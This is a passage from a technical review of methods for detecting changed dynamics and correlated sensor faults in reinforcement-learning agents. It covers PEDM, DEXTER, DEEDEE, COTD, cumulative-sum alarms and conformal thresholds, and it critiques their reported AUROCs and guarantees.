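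PEDM's developers define the changes it should detect as severe ones that make the policy perform worse, but its best result was on CartPole, where the average reward fell by only 2%. The reward fell by 15% on HalfCheetah and 9% on Pusher. The paper lists a change of plus 12% for Reacher, which is probably a loss, since Reacher's rewards are negative and the paper describes CartPole as the exception to a visible drop in reward. PEDM measures whether actions have different effects, so it can detect a change that a good policy copes with.

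Minor changes altered the values by 1% or applied a weak force. PEDM's AUROC on these changes was 0.55 on CartPole, 0.53 on HalfCheetah, 0.58 on Pusher and 0.47 on Reacher, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Haider and colleagues consider the misses acceptable because the reward changed by 1% at most. That is fair if the fault stays small, but if a joint loses 1% of its strength every week, a one-step detector will miss the fault until the loss has grown.

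There is less evidence about changes between these extremes. When Haider and colleagues varied the force on Reacher's forearm, PEDM detected the change well even at forces that reduced the reward only slightly. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues multiplied every movement of a simulated lunar lander by a constant, and PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.61 when movements were 15% larger to 0.93 when they were 120% larger.

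Prashant and colleagues got lower scores for PEDM, from 0.648 on a lunar lander to 0.799 on Ant, a four-legged robot, with 0.691 on their version of CartPole. Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap. They drew the changed parameters at random from wide ranges that include the training value, so some of the changed episodes were nearly normal. They also ended each episode at the first alarm and counted that as a single correct or false detection, whereas Haider and colleagues scored every step. Prashant and colleagues' own detector learns to reconstruct the next state given the current one. On the same changed environments, it scored from 0.733 to 0.814 and did better than PEDM in all four tasks.

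PEDM also reacts to faulty sensors, although its developers' definition excludes them. With random noise on the readings, its AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 in all seven environments of an earlier benchmark. It detected slow sensor drift less well, with an AUROC of 0.57 on CartPole and 0.65 on HalfCheetah, presumably because slow drift adds very little error at any one step.

### Why the spread of predictions misses a changed world

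The spread of the draws scored 0.49 on CartPole, where the prediction error scored 0.96. Both measures use the same five networks and the same draws, but only the prediction error also uses the observed next state. The gap suggests that ensemble uncertainty is not a reliable general-purpose detector.

Resampling does not help, because every resampled dataset contains only the old response to each command. If a motor later loses half its strength, all five networks still predict the old response as confidently as before.

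On CartPole, the nearest-neighbour search over states also scored 0.49, so the states were about as familiar as before the change. The spread depends only on the state and action, so it could hardly have detected the change. On Reacher, the same search scored 0.78, so the change did carry the arm into less familiar states, yet the spread still scored only 0.48. This fits a conjecture by Haider and colleagues that the networks often make similar, wrong and overconfident predictions in abnormal states.

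This spread combines disagreement between the networks with the noise each network predicts, so it does not measure disagreement alone. Mittag and colleagues tested disagreement separately in their comparison of fifteen detectors. When they multiplied every change of state by a constant, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.536 on a lunar lander, compared with 0.790 for PEDM. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, the figures were 0.587 and 0.948.

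On Breakout, a simplified video game, the order reversed, with disagreement scoring 0.843 and PEDM 0.727. The likely reason is that the researchers altered the observations returned to the policy, not the game's physics, which produced inputs unlike any in training. A plain distance from the training states scored 0.835 there, compared with about 0.54 on the lander and Acrobot. Disagreement can thus detect changed dynamics when the change also makes the inputs unfamiliar, but a distance measure may then detect the change too, with less computation.

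Uncertainty about value could, however, give an earlier warning than prediction error. Prashant and colleagues describe a transition that is normal even though the estimated value of the state is uncertain. They attribute the uncertainty to states further along the route, where the agent lacks experience. An alarm based on this uncertainty could therefore go off before the robot reaches those states, while prediction error stays low until it does.

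### Large errors when nothing has changed

A walking robot's foot strike is harder to predict than the swing of its leg. Suppose the error in predicted forward speed normally stays below 0.01 metres per second during the swing but reaches 0.05 at foot strike. A single threshold for both has to be above 0.05, say 0.06, so it will miss a fault that causes errors of 0.04 during the swing, four times the normal maximum for that phase.

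PEDM's random draws do not remove this problem. They spread out where the networks predict more noise, but the smallest squared error still grows. If all the noise doubles, the typical score on a normal step quadruples. The likelihood score in the table in effect corrects for this by dividing each error by the size expected for that state and action, but it did worse than the plain error in all four tasks, most clearly on HalfCheetah, which has the largest state.

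Haider and colleagues explain that when a state contains many numbers, tiny prediction errors can make the likelihood unreliable. For example, if a network predicts one joint angle with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.001 and the angle is off by 0.01, that error alone adds 50 to the negative log-likelihood, even though the robot may be running normally. A developer who normalises the errors can limit this effect by setting a minimum σ, which the detector uses whenever the network predicts a smaller value.

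Unfamiliar states also cause large prediction errors. PEDM's networks learn only from runs of the finished policy, which rarely falls, so they have little or no data on a robot down on one knee. Their predictions there may be poor, and the detector may raise an alarm although the floor and motors are fine. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that the dynamics have changed.

Prashant and colleagues argue that dynamics models miss unfamiliar states, but they did not test PEDM on such states. PEDM probably detects them unreliably. When the cart was pushed far from its mark, its return caused no unusual prediction errors because a simple linear rule still held there, but a neural network trained on a few thousand transitions of a walking robot has no such rule to use.

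Broader data would make the alarm easier to interpret. The developer could add transitions from earlier in training, when the robot still fell often, or have it take some random actions during recording. The networks could then predict a fall correctly, and a large error during a fall would be evidence that something in the robot or floor had changed. But an ordinary fall would no longer raise an alarm, so the developer would need a separate detector for unfamiliar states.

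Random actions also help when the policy's own data can be used to estimate only a combined coefficient, as with the cart. A model may learn s' = 1.3s + 2a instead of the true s' = 0.9s + a and still predict correctly while the policy is in control. If an operator takes over and pushes with a = 0.5 at the mark, the cart moves to 0.5 on average but the model predicts 1.0, so the detector will raise an alarm even though the cart is working normally. A software update to the policy can cause the same false alarm, so the developer should refit the detector whenever the policy changes.

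For the same reason, the action adds little information while the original policy is running. Mittag and colleagues compared their transition detector with and without the action as an input, and including the action raised the average AUROC by only 0.010. They suggest the gain was small because their policies were mostly deterministic, so the state largely determined the action.

### Hidden variables and a braking car

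One-step prediction works only if the state and action contain enough information to predict the next state. Haider and colleagues tested PEDM only on tasks that meet this condition and left other tasks to future work. Many real machines don't meet it. For example, a car's engine takes time to respond, so the car's current acceleration depends on what the driver did a moment ago. The same speed and pedal position can therefore produce different accelerations, and a model that receives only the current values will make large errors even when nothing is wrong with the car.

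Randomised training causes a similar difficulty. If friction varied between training episodes but the state does not include it, each network learns one wide forecast that covers both slippery and rough floors. Even a floor outside the training range may then produce steps that fall within the forecast. The usual remedy is to give the model some recent history, as RMA does for its policy.

Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, did this for emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. Every tenth of a second, their agent receives its speed and the distance to the obstacle ahead, then brakes or accelerates. A separate network estimates the distance from camera images. Because CARLA's cars respond to the pedal with a delay, Gardille and Ahmad added previous distances, speeds and actions to the state.

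Their detector uses a single network to predict the next state and a second one, trained on other normal runs, to predict how large the error usually is in each situation. This is the normalisation that the foot-strike example calls for. The detector then tests whether the errors over the last T steps have an average different from zero:

τ = D̄ / (σ̂/√T),

where D̄ is the average error and σ̂ is its expected size at a single step. In normal running the errors scatter around zero and largely cancel, while a changed car produces errors that lean to one side. With T = 50, an average error of about 0.28σ̂ is enough to reach the usual 5% significance level, although no single step would look unusual. The formula assumes independent errors, so errors that persist from one step to the next would trigger the test too often.

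Gardille and Ahmad tested a 10% increase in the car's acceleration and a change in weather from clear midday to heavy rain at sunset. Each change sometimes caused the agent to hit the obstacle. The test detected the acceleration change with an AUROC of 0.82 and the weather change with an AUROC of 0.93. Dividing by the predicted error size made the test more sensitive to subtle changes. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one scenario, but it shows that a 10% change can be both dangerous and detectable. The tests of 1% and severe changes don't cover this range.

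The test needed more than 50 samples, or five seconds of data, to give significant results. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in that time. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in two seconds. The detector could therefore report a stronger engine during ordinary driving, but it would be too slow to help if the change appeared during an emergency.

The rain is also a sensor problem, not a change in the car. It made the image network overestimate the distance to the obstacle, and the detector cannot distinguish this from a change in the engine or brakes. It would also miss some overestimates. At 10 metres per second, the distance should fall by 1 metre at each step. If the reading is always 20% too high, it falls by 1.2 metres, and the detector can pick up the difference. If the reading is always 5 metres too high, it still falls by 1 metre, so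 a model that has learned to expect this fall makes no prediction error, even though the car brakes 5 metres too late.

Averaging the errors can also hide a change, as it does for the cart with the reversed coefficient. After the change, the cart's prediction error is −s plus noise. The cart spends as much time to the left of its mark as to the right, so the errors still average zero. They cancel more completely than before because the cart now tends to change sides at each step. Over a long window, the average error varies only about a third as much as in training, so the altered cart would score as more normal on the test than the original.

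## Detecting changes that show only over many steps

Some changes leave each transition plausible on its own. If a walking robot's knee sensor is normally off by a degree or so, one reading that is a degree too high doesn't indicate a fault. A second of readings that are all a degree too high suggests one, but a detector that scores each step separately misses the pattern.

### Why each step can look normal

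Three kinds of fault show only over many steps. The first is correlated sensor error. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which produces a series of similar errors instead of random misreadings.

Slow wear is another change that shows only over many steps. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, a multiplier on a simulated lander's movements rises steadily over 200 steps. If it ends at 2.2, it grows by only 0.006 per step, so the first steps after the fault begins are almost identical to normal ones.

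The third is delay, where the same benchmark replaces each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed observation is still a real state from a normal run, so it is as close to the training states as an observation without delay.

Two series of sensor errors show what is lost by scoring one step at a time. In the first, each error is independent, with a standard deviation of one degree. In the second, each error is 0.95 times the previous one plus a random shock:

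Y_t = 0.95 Y_{t−1} + ε_t.

With shocks of one degree, the variance of this series would settle at 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3. Shrinking the shocks to 0.31 degrees brings it back to 1, the same as in the first series. Ten errors from the first series might be

0.9, −1.3, 0.4, −0.2, 1.6, −0.7, 0.1, −1.1, 0.8, 0.5.

Starting from the same value and using the same shocks, scaled down, the second series gives

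0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7.

No single error in the second series is unusual. In the long run, a detector that flags errors of more than three degrees will flag 0.3% of readings in each series. But the average of ten errors has a standard deviation of 0.32 degrees in the first series and 0.92 in the second. The average is more than one degree from zero 0.16% of the time in the first series and 28% of the time in the second.

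### A predictor with memory

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It predicts each number in the observation from earlier observations, without using the actions. It is also a quantile network, so it can generate random samples from its predicted distribution instead of a single best guess. The detector draws eight samples from each model in an ensemble of five. The anomaly score is the average absolute difference between these 40 samples and the actual reading.

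The detector can also predict Δ steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Suppose a sensor drifts upwards by 0.01 degrees per step while the true angle stays constant. A one-step prediction starts from a reading that already contains almost all of the drift, so it is off by only about 0.01 degrees, while a prediction made 20 steps earlier is off by 0.2 degrees. The drawback is that the fault must accumulate for Δ steps before the prediction reflects it, so Danesh and Fern treat Δ as a minimum delay.

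Danesh and Fern's benchmark covers seven simulated environments, with 10,000 normal runs in each. Four of the eight types of fault affect the sensors: random noise, a reading stuck at zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, and drift. The other four affect the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, changed gravity, and changed body parts. They avoided faults that quickly made the policy fail, because a robot that has already fallen is trivial to detect.

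Longer horizons made detecting sensor drift considerably easier but detecting stuck sensors harder, and the average over all eight types barely changed. Memory helped more consistently. On Acrobot, a network with memory had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.783 for a similar network that received a fixed window of past readings instead. On Ant, the figures were 0.865 and 0.798.

The alarm results were weaker than the AUROCs. Averaged over the four prediction models that Danesh and Fern compared, alarms came about five to seven steps after the fault, but the detectors also raised alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps. On CartPole, where the false-alarm rate was 18%, detecting changed dynamics took 6.8 steps. An alarm that went off at random on 18% of steps would take 5.6 steps on average. The comparison is rough because real alarms come in bunches, but it suggests that much of the apparent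 speed came from frequent false alarms. Danesh and Fern call for false-alarm rates orders of magnitude lower.

### Test environments with correlated noise

These faults all change the size of the readings or the physics as well as the correlation. Nasvytis and colleagues designed environments in which noise is present from the start and only its correlation changes. They train the policy with independent noise. During each test run, the noise becomes correlated at a random moment with its value either one or two steps earlier, and stays correlated until the end.

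The simplest environment, ARTS, consists of a single stream of noise. ARNO adds the noise to the agent's observations, as a faulty sensor would. ARNS adds it to the state itself before each transition, so the dynamics change. ARNO and ARNS have three noise levels, which lower the reward of a policy trained with that noise by about 1%, 25% and 50%.

Nasvytis and colleagues write that the magnitude of the noise stays constant when the correlation changes. Keeping it constant requires smaller shocks, as in the example above, but the paper does not describe this adjustment. Without it, the detectors could be responding to larger noise. The results on ARTS suggest that the magnitude did stay constant, because PEDM, which scores one-step prediction errors, had an AUROC of 0.51 there. A tenfold rise in variance should have increased those errors noticeably.

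### Describing a window of readings

Nasvytis and colleagues propose DEXTER, a detector that treats each number in the state as a separate time series and has no dynamics model. At every step, it takes the last ten states and uses the software library tsfresh to calculate 794 features of each series, such as its minimum, its number of peaks, its frequency spectrum and the correlation between successive values.

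An isolation forest turns the features into an anomaly score. It consists of many random trees, each of which repeatedly splits the training windows into two groups at a random cut-off on one feature. A window with unusual features tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. The fewer splits it takes on average to isolate a new window, the higher its score. DEXTER fits one forest for each number in the state and averages their scores.

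The table gives AUROCs averaged over the noise levels and both kinds of correlation. OCD and Chan's method are changepoint detectors from statistics, designed to find changes in many data streams at once.

| Environment | DEXTER | OCD | Chan's method | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS (noise only) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| ARNO, CartPole | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| ARNO, Acrobot | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
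| ARNO, Reacher | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| ARNS, CartPole | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| ARNS, Reacher | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

PEDM's score on ARTS follows from how prediction error is calculated. The best forecast of independent noise is its average, so the prediction error is the size of the noise, which hasn't changed. OCD looks for shifts in the average error, so it can detect the long runs of errors in the same direction that correlated noise produces.

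DEXTER does much worse on Reacher, especially when the noise affects the dynamics. PEDM averaged 0.67 on Reacher with noisy observations, but it scored 0.81 to 0.87 when the noise was correlated with the previous step and about 0.5 when it was correlated with the step before that.

Two features of the evaluation make the detectors look better than they would in use. First, Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a detector whose score falls when the fault begins can still rate well, even though an alarm that responds only to high scores would miss the fault. Second, the AUROC compares steps before the fault with steps after it. Mittag and colleagues found that scores can drift over an episode even when nothing is wrong, and this drift can raise the AUROC.

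That drift may explain why DEXTER did worse on severe changes than on minor ones in the earlier CartPole tests of changed dynamics. It scored 0.72 to 0.76 for minor changes and 0.55 to 0.71 for severe ones. A detector that responded mainly to the change should do better when the change is larger. PEDM scored 0.90 or more on all five severe changes.

### Adding up small deviations

A window forgets everything that happened before it. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, derive it from the log-likelihood ratio,

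ℓ(e) = log(f₁(e)/f₀(e)),

where e is the latest anomaly score, f₀ is the distribution of scores before the change and f₁ is the distribution after it. On average, ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it. Its running total therefore tends to fall until the change and rise afterwards, so the detector raises an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the change raises their average from v to v + δ. The squared terms in the two densities cancel, which leaves

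ℓ(e) = (δ/σ²)(e − v − δ/2).

The factor δ/σ² only changes the scale, so the detector can drop it and adjust the threshold. With k = δ/2, the height above the lowest point follows the rule

g = max(0, g + e − v − k).

The constant k, called the slack, is half the size of the shift that the detector should catch. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long normal run from building up a large negative total. Without it, if normal steps lowered the total by 0.5 on average and steps after a change raised it by 0.5, the total would take about 1,000 steps to return to zero after a change that followed 1,000 normal steps.

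In the example below, v = 1.0, k = 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 2. The change occurs after step 4.

| Step | Score e | e − v − k | Total g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 (alarm) |

The highest single score, 2.4, occurs at step 2, before the change, so a threshold on single scores can't detect the change without also flagging that step. The spike's effect on the cumulative sum disappears within two steps, and the sum triggers an alarm on the fifth step after the change.

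According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for a given average time between false alarms, no rule has a shorter worst-case detection delay than CUSUM. The proof assumes independent data and known distributions before and after the change. A weaker version of the result holds for dependent data under further conditions. A threshold on single scores is optimal for a different goal, which Xie and colleagues describe as the highest chance of detecting the change at the moment it occurs.

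The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. For normally distributed scores, it is approximately 2 log(N)/(δ/σ)² steps, where N is the average number of steps between false alarms. At the walker's 125 steps a second, one false alarm an hour means N = 450,000. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 26 steps, or 0.2 seconds, to detect, and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 2,600 steps, or 21 seconds. A standard textbook setting, with a slack of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five, would be far too sensitive for the walker. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this setting gives a false alarm every 465 samples on average, or every 3.7 seconds at the walker's rate.

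### What the running total adds to DEXTER

DEXTER+C applies the cumulative sum to DEXTER's scores. It sets v to the average score on held-out normal data and chooses the threshold so that about 1% of normal episodes raise an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues built PEDM+C the same way for comparison. They measured the average number of steps until an alarm, and if a run raised no alarm, they recorded the maximum episode length, about 200 steps.

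On ARTS, DEXTER+C took 20 steps to raise an alarm when the noise was correlated with the previous step and 28 when it was correlated with the step before that. PEDM+C never raised an alarm in either case, which is recorded as 200 steps. On CartPole with noisy observations, DEXTER+C took 13 to 23 steps and PEDM+C took 79 to 199. Since both detectors use the same rule, the difference comes from the scores. Adding up PEDM's scores does not help if their average stays the same. The paper gives no detection times for DEXTER with a threshold on single scores, so it is unclear how much the running total itself speeds up detection.

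DEXTER+C can be slow. On Reacher with noisy dynamics, it took 194 to 199 steps when the noise was correlated with the previous step, so it almost never raised an alarm in time. On the severe changes to CartPole, PEDM+C needed one to three steps, while DEXTER+C needed 50 or more and missed one kind of change altogether.

DEXTER+C can raise too many false alarms in deployment, for two reasons. It has no slack, so its total does not tend to fall during normal running and wanders further the longer the run lasts. In the published pseudocode, the total also resets to zero during deployment but not during calibration, which would roughly double the false-alarm rate even in runs as long as the calibration episodes. If the total's steps were independent, then with both problems, a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of calibration episodes would give them in about 40% of runs four times as long.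 Adding a positive slack and using the same reset in calibration and deployment would fix both problems.

### Two features instead of 794

Aljaafari and colleagues kept DEXTER's isolation forests but replaced the 794 features with two. Their detector, DEEDEE, calculates both from a window of the last ten readings, although the paper's abstract describes an episode mean and a comparison with the training data. One feature is the average of the window, and the other is the similarity between the newest reading x₁₀ and the nine before it:

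1.5 exp(−d/σ²), with d = Σ (x₁₀ − x_i)².

Here σ is a setting that controls how quickly the similarity falls, which the researchers tuned on 100 further episodes.

The roughly 600-fold saving over DEXTER is in training time. Training on 45 episodes took about two seconds for DEEDEE, 20 minutes for DEXTER and four minutes for PEDM, so the saving over PEDM is about 110-fold. These times do not show how much faster DEEDEE scores each step on a running robot.

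DEEDEE detected correlated noise better than DEXTER, but it was slightly worse on the earlier tests of changed dynamics. The reported accuracy gain of about five percentage points refers to AUROC with noisy observations, where DEEDEE averaged 0.86 over CartPole and Reacher and DEXTER averaged 0.81. The gain was larger with noisy dynamics, where DEEDEE scored 0.79 and DEXTER 0.70. On severe changes to Reacher's dynamics, DEEDEE averaged 0.68, against 0.89 for PEDM.

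Aljaafari and colleagues find it surprising that DEEDEE detects correlated noise without measuring correlation, and they leave the explanation to future work. The two series of sensor errors show that both features measure correlation indirectly. Correlation almost triples the standard deviation of the window's average, from 0.32 to 0.92. It also makes successive readings more alike, which lowers the expected value of d from 18 to 3.9.

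The other 792 features may even make the change harder to detect. An isolation forest chooses features at random, so most of its splits will use features the change does not affect. When Aljaafari and colleagues removed the average and kept only the similarity, the AUROC on the noisy-observation tests was still 0.82, about the same as DEXTER's.

### What DEEDEE's success says about the tests

Aljaafari and colleagues credit this success to similarities between anomalies, but it may be due more to the tests, because a correlation of 0.95 is so strong that almost any summary of ten readings will change. Results in these environments show that one-step detectors can miss correlated noise, but not that detecting it requires a rich description of the time series. Aljaafari and colleagues also ask whether DEEDEE can tell one kind of noise from another and call for harder benchmarks, including some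 with anomalies that an adversary designed to escape detection.

The cart from the earlier examples suggests one such test. When its combined coefficient reverses, the cart keeps crossing its mark, so the average of ten positions stays closer to zero. The standard deviation of that average falls from 0.51 to 0.19 times that of a single position. An isolation forest detects outlying values, so it would score these averages as more normal than before. The expected value of d rises by only 17%, so DEEDEE would probably miss the change. DEXTER calculates the correlation between successive positions, which changes sign, but this is only one of hundreds of features.

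A delay is even harder for both detectors. If all of a sensor's readings arrive ten steps late, the robot could have produced every window of them in normal running, so a detector has to compare the readings with something that is not delayed, such as the actions. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, a detector based on window features scored 0.533 on delayed observations.

### What a window costs

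After a change, a ten-step window takes ten steps to fill with changed readings, which is only 0.08 seconds for the walker. But ten readings give a poor estimate of a correlation, and detecting slow wear may require a window of thousands of steps. DEXTER uses a window length fixed in advance, and Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using several lengths at once.

Averaging over the numbers in the state weakens the signal further. If a faulty knee sensor raises the score of one forest by 0.2, the average over the walker's 17 forests rises by only 0.012. Aljaafari and colleagues warn that averaging can weaken the signal in this way in systems with many readings. Neither detector was designed to pick up a change in how two readings vary together.

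An alarm from a window also reveals little about what has changed. A higher average knee angle may come from a faulty sensor, a steady force on the leg, or a posture the robot rarely adopted in training. Because DEXTER and DEEDEE don't use the actions, they can't check whether the knee still responds normally to commands. Keeping the 17 scores separate would at least show a technician which reading to examine first.

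## Combining detectors and setting the alarm threshold

A robot may enter an unfamiliar state or lose power in a motor, and most detectors respond well to only one of these. A developer can build a single detector for both or run several side by side. Either way, the developer has to choose the score that triggers the alarm, usually without examples of the changes it should catch. Data from normal operation are enough to limit false alarms, but they can't guarantee that the detector will catch a real change.

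### One detector for unfamiliar states and changed dynamics

Prashant and colleagues designed their detector, COTD, for both kinds of change. It uses conditional variational autoencoders (CVAEs), neural networks that compress an input into a short random code and then rebuild it using side information. Here the input is the next state s', and the side information is the current state s. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the rebuilt and observed next states.

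The developer trains the CVAEs on transitions that the finished policy makes in its training environment, so the CVAEs learn to reconstruct s' accurately for pairs (s, s') that occur often. A pair can be rare because the robot seldom visits s, as with a kneeling posture, or because s normally leads to a different next state, as with a familiar stride on a slippery floor. The reconstruction error should therefore rise in both cases.

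PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models, has to predict the next state s' without access to it, whereas a CVAE receives the observed s' and only has to reproduce it. A network that copies its input too well may also reproduce states absent from its training data. Mittag and colleagues note that highly expressive autoencoders sometimes do this. COTD also leaves out the action, which matters little as long as the policy is fixed and deterministic.

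COTD contains five CVAEs with different initial weights. For calibration, the policy runs for M more steps in the training environment, and the developer sorts the resulting 5M errors into one list. To reduce false alarms, COTD raises an alarm in deployment only if all five errors for a transition reach a threshold taken from that list. Prashant and colleagues expect a larger ensemble to reduce false alarms further, but with shrinking gains and slower detection. They also report that rebuilding the state two steps ahead, instead of one, makes detection more accurate but later.

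### Results for each kind of change

The tests used a lunar lander, the four-legged Ant, a pendulum and CartPole, with 2,000 episodes in each. The researchers left 1,000 of these episodes unaltered, perturbed the policy's actions at random in 500, and set physical parameters to random values in the other 500. They tested for unfamiliar states within the unaltered episodes by comparing rare, noisy states, such as a pendulum at high speed, with common, predictable ones.

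The table compares COTD's AUROCs with those of PEDM, DEXTER and two uncertainty detectors. DEXTER scores windows of readings. One of the uncertainty detectors, UBOOD, uses dropout to estimate how uncertain the agent is about future reward, and the other uses DropConnect.

| Environment and change | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER | DropConnect | UBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, unfamiliar states | 0.852 | – | – | 0.610 | 0.850 |
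| Lander, parameters | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.581 | 0.548 | 0.583 |
| Lander, perturbed actions | 0.809 | 0.663 | 0.733 | – | – |
| Ant, unfamiliar states | 0.936 | – | – | 0.606 | 0.877 |
| Ant, parameters | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.512 | 0.641 | 0.376 |
| Ant, perturbed actions | 0.768 | 0.744 | 0.829 | – | – |
| Pendulum, unfamiliar states | 0.797 | – | – | 0.598 | 0.823 |
| Pendulum, parameters | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.579 | 0.625 | 0.614 |
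| Pendulum, perturbed actions | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.814 | – | – |
| CartPole, unfamiliar states | 0.771 | – | – | 0.694 | 0.755 |
| CartPole, parameters | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.669 |
| CartPole, perturbed actions | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.779 | – | – |

COTD has the highest score in only six of the twelve rows. Its main strength is that it never scores very low, with a minimum AUROC of 0.696. UBOOD closely matches it on unfamiliar states, and DEXTER beats it on perturbed actions in three of the four environments.

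How well a detector works can depend heavily on the kind of change. On Ant, UBOOD's AUROC is 0.877 for unfamiliar states but 0.376 for changed parameters, where the researchers varied only the strength of the joint torques. A score that far below 0.5 means the agent was usually less uncertain after the change than before it, so an operator relying on UBOOD would have had more reason to trust the altered robot than the normal one.

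The dashes for PEDM and DEXTER matter just as much. Prashant and colleagues left those cells blank because they consider it inappropriate to test a detector on something it wasn't intended to do. The claim that these detectors can't detect unfamiliar states is therefore untested. PEDM may detect some of them, because Haider and colleagues found that its error was slightly higher in the short opening phase of CartPole and Pusher episodes, where data are sparse. A direct test would have needed no new episodes, because the unaltered runs already supplied the false-positive rates for the other columns.

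The blanks also distort the paper's overall scores. On the lander, COTD scores 0.807 overall and PEDM scores 0.648, but only COTD's score includes the unfamiliar states, which raise its average. On the changes that both detectors were tested on, COTD still leads, but by a smaller margin, averaging 0.762 to PEDM's 0.648.

### How conformal prediction limits false alarms

COTD takes its threshold from conformal prediction, a general method for turning scores into decisions with a known error rate. Suppose a developer has n scores from normal running and will accept a false-alarm rate of α. In the standard recipe, as *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets it out, the threshold is the score with rank

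⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. A new normal score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions before, between and after the old ones. Only five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the detector. A detector that output random numbers would have the same 5% bound and would catch 5% of shifted cases.

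The argument requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but successive steps of a walking robot do not, because a foot strike follows a swing and a stumble affects many steps in a row. Normal scores can also drift during an episode, so a threshold set on the early steps may be wrong for the later ones. Calibrating on the detector's training data also breaks exchangeability, because errors on those data tend to be smaller than errors on new runs.

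Even with exchangeable scores, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this average offers little assurance to someone who has only one set. If many teams each collected 99 independent normal scores, about 44% of them would have a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about one in twenty would have a rate above 9%. Bates and colleagues derive stricter thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate within the target for a chosen share of calibration sets, though these sometimes miss more real outliers.

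Combining evidence over many steps needs similar care. A conformal p-value is roughly the share of normal scores at least as extreme as the new one, and Fisher's test is a standard way to combine several p-values. Bates and colleagues show that a Fisher test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a real rate of about 20.5% when there are three times as many test points as calibration points and both sets are large. The test assumes the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually low scores by chance, every later step looks slightly abnormal.

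### The claim of guaranteed detection

Prashant and colleagues instead choose the threshold to control the detection rate. The user picks δ, and COTD's threshold is the δ-quantile of the normal errors. According to the paper, this guarantees that the detector will catch a fraction 1 − δ of OOD transitions.

With δ = 0.05, however, about 95% of normal errors are above that threshold. If the calibration list held just 20 errors, the threshold would be the smallest of them. A detector with one CVAE would therefore flag about 95% of normal transitions. With five CVAEs whose errors were independent and identically distributed, all five would exceed the threshold on 0.95⁵, or 77%, of normal transitions. Networks trained on the same data tend to have high errors on the same transitions, which would push the figure up towards 95%. Even at 77%, the first false alarm would come after 1.3 steps on average.

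The likely cause is an inverted scale. The paper's background section describes conformal prediction for a score that is high when an observation fits the data, so it accepts scores above the δ-quantile. A reconstruction error is low when an observation fits, so the detection algorithm accepts errors below the threshold, but it still uses the δ-quantile instead of the (1 − δ)-quantile. With that correction, COTD would flag at most about 5% of exchangeable normal transitions, because all five errors can't exceed the threshold more often than a typical one does. The guarantee would then apply to false alarms instead of detection.

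Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also makes the false-positive rate high, and they leave reducing it to further work. They don't report either rate at a fixed δ. The AUROCs in the table summarise all possible thresholds, so the inverted quantile doesn't affect them and they don't test the guarantee.

Even flagging most normal transitions would not secure the guarantee, because the calibration list contains no shifted errors and any claim about detection needs an assumption about them. For a single CVAE, the assumption is that shifted errors fall below the threshold no more often than normal errors do, which is at most 5% of the time. This is plausible for a large disturbance, but some changes make errors smaller.

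The cart from the earlier examples illustrates this when the score is the size of its prediction error. The error normally has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 5% of errors are smaller than 0.0063 in size, so a detector that flags anything larger has a "guaranteed" detection rate of 95%. If a new track halves the random noise, about 10% of errors are below 0.0063, and the detector flags only about 90% of the steps on that track.

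The requirement for five CVAEs is stricter, because all five errors must exceed the threshold together on at least 95% of shifted transitions. It would be enough for each error to fall below the threshold on at most 1% of shifted transitions, since the five chances of a miss add up to at most 5%. If shifted errors had the same distribution as normal ones and the models were independent, COTD would detect 77% of shifted transitions, the same share that it flags among normal transitions.

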